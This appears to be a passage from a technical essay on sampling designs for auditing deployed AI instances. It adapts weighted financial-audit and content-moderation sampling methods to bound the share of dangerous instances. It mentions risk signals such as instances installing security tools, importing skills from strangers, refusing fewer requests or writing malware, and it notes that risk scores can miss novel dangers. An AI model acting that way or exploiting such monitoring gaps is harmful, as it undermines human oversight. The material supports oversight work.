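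Testing every heavy instance looks good in the table mainly because it uses 100 extra tests. If the evaluator used all 160 tests on the half-and-half mixture, the two limits would be 3.6% and 3.5%. The certainty design is worth the extra tests when an exceedance in a heavy instance would be particularly harmful, because the evaluator learns the result for every heavy instance. It works best for a fleet with a handful of very large instances, which the evaluator can test without using most of the available tests.

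### Using predictions to choose instances

The volume of adaptation is only one clue that an instance may be dangerous. An operator may also know that the instance has installed security tools, imported skills from strangers or recently begun to refuse fewer requests. Software could combine such clues into a risk score for each instance, and the evaluator could select high-scoring instances more often. Two existing methods use scores this way for other problems, and neither relies on the scores being right.

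*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* considers an auditor whose software predicts the taint of every transaction. If the predictions are known to be accurate, the auditor selects transactions in proportion to value times predicted taint. This weight has no square root because an accurate prediction gives the size of the error, while a risk score gives only the chance of a yes-or-no result.

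This version requires every prediction to be within a known percentage of the truth. That is unrealistic for AI instances, because the predicted risk would have to be exactly zero for every instance below the threshold, so the evaluator would already need to know which instances those are.

If the accuracy of the predictions is unknown, the paper recommends selecting by value alone and using the predictions afterwards to adjust the estimate. If the selected transactions have higher predicted taints, on average, than expected given the selection chances, the sample probably also contains more error than usual, so the method adjusts the estimate downward. The method estimates the size of the adjustment from earlier selections, and the adjustment shrinks towards zero if the predictions are unrelated to the errors.

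The confidence interval stays valid even when the predictions are bad. For each possible value of the misstated share, the method tracks an imaginary gambler who bets that the true share is different. If that value is correct, the bets are fair, because the auditor knows each transaction's chance of selection and sets each bet before seeing the result. A gambler making fair bets has at most a 5% chance of ever turning $1 into $20. The auditor rules out every value whose gambler has reached $20, and the remaining values form a 95% interval. Bad predictions make the gamblers win more slowly, which widens the interval.

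The researchers tested these designs mostly on simulated accounts, in which large transactions were typically 10 to 1,000 times the size of small ones. Selecting by value gave narrower intervals than selecting with equal chances in all four scenarios, including two in which small transactions had the larger taints. Using predictions within 10% of the true taints for selection reduced the number of audits further. Predictions of unknown accuracy also helped when they were closely related to the true taints, but the benefit shrank as the relationship weakened.

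An evaluator could use the same method for the volume-weighted share, replacing recorded value with adaptation volume and taint with a result of 0 or 1. The method also lets the evaluator stop testing as soon as the interval is narrow enough, which would save money if each capability test takes hours.

Pinterest's system for measuring policy-violating posts lets predictions affect selection directly. Dobi and colleagues give each post a weight based on its views C and a risk score s from the company's safety models:

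Weight = C^ν × (s^γ + ε)

The exponent ν controls how much views affect selection, and γ controls how much the score does. With ν = 1 and γ = 0, the system selects in proportion to views alone. Pinterest sets both to 1, so a post with twice the views and three times the score is about six times as likely to be selected. The small constant ε gives even the lowest-scoring posts a chance of being selected, and posts without a score get a typical one, such as the day's median. A separate AI model then labels the selected posts, and the estimate corrects for their unequal chances of selection.

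Over a year of daily use, adding the risk score increased the proportion of violating posts in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas. More violations in the sample make the estimate more precise for the same number of labels. In a simulation with 10,000 labels, setting γ to 1 instead of 0 narrowed the 95% interval by about 46%.

Relying too heavily on the score widened the interval. With γ at 4, a fifth of the sampled posts violated the policy, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with γ at 1. The few violating posts with low scores were very unlikely to be selected, so each one that was selected counted for a very large number of others. Dobi and colleagues recommend the smallest γ that finds enough violations.

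They also simulated a risk score that had become less accurate over time. The estimates stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average, but the intervals widened by 27% with moderate deterioration and 63% with severe deterioration. That is reassuring for a system that labels at least 10,000 posts a day, but an evaluator with only 60 tests has one small sample, and the estimate from it can be far off even if the average over many such samples would be right.

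### A known chance for every instance

Both methods divide each result by the item's chance of selection, so the evaluator has to know that chance, and it must be above zero. If an instance could never have been selected, no correction can make the estimate account for it.

A small unknown selection bias can cause serious errors. In Kawano and colleagues' experiment on rejected responses, the intervals failed badly even though the correlation between being selected and the user's rating was only 0.029. The selected responses alone would not have revealed the problem.

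Predictions are also most likely to fail for the instances that matter most. Kawano and colleagues cite research on methods that use older models' results to choose a few benchmark questions and predict a new model's full score. When the new model was more accurate than the older ones, none consistently predicted its full score better than its average on a random set of questions did. A risk score based on past instances could similarly miss one that is dangerous in a new way.

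The chance therefore has to be large enough to be useful, as well as above zero. An instance with a one-in-a-billion chance is selectable in principle, but 60 draws will almost certainly miss it. The evaluator can guarantee a reasonable minimum by dividing the draws three ways:

pᵢ = ⅓ × (share of total volume) + ⅓ × (1 ÷ N) + ⅓ × (share of total risk score)

On average, 20 of the 60 draws then follow the risk score. The reweighting factors for both shares are at most 3, so after a clean sample the 95% limits on the volume-weighted share and the instance share are at most 14.6%, even if the risk score is worthless. The half-and-half mixture gave limits of just under 10%, so the evaluator accepts somewhat looser limits for a better chance of finding a dangerous instance.

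If an evaluator tests an instance because of a tip, such as a report that it has been writing malware, they should exclude the result from the random sample's calculations unless a random draw also selects that instance.
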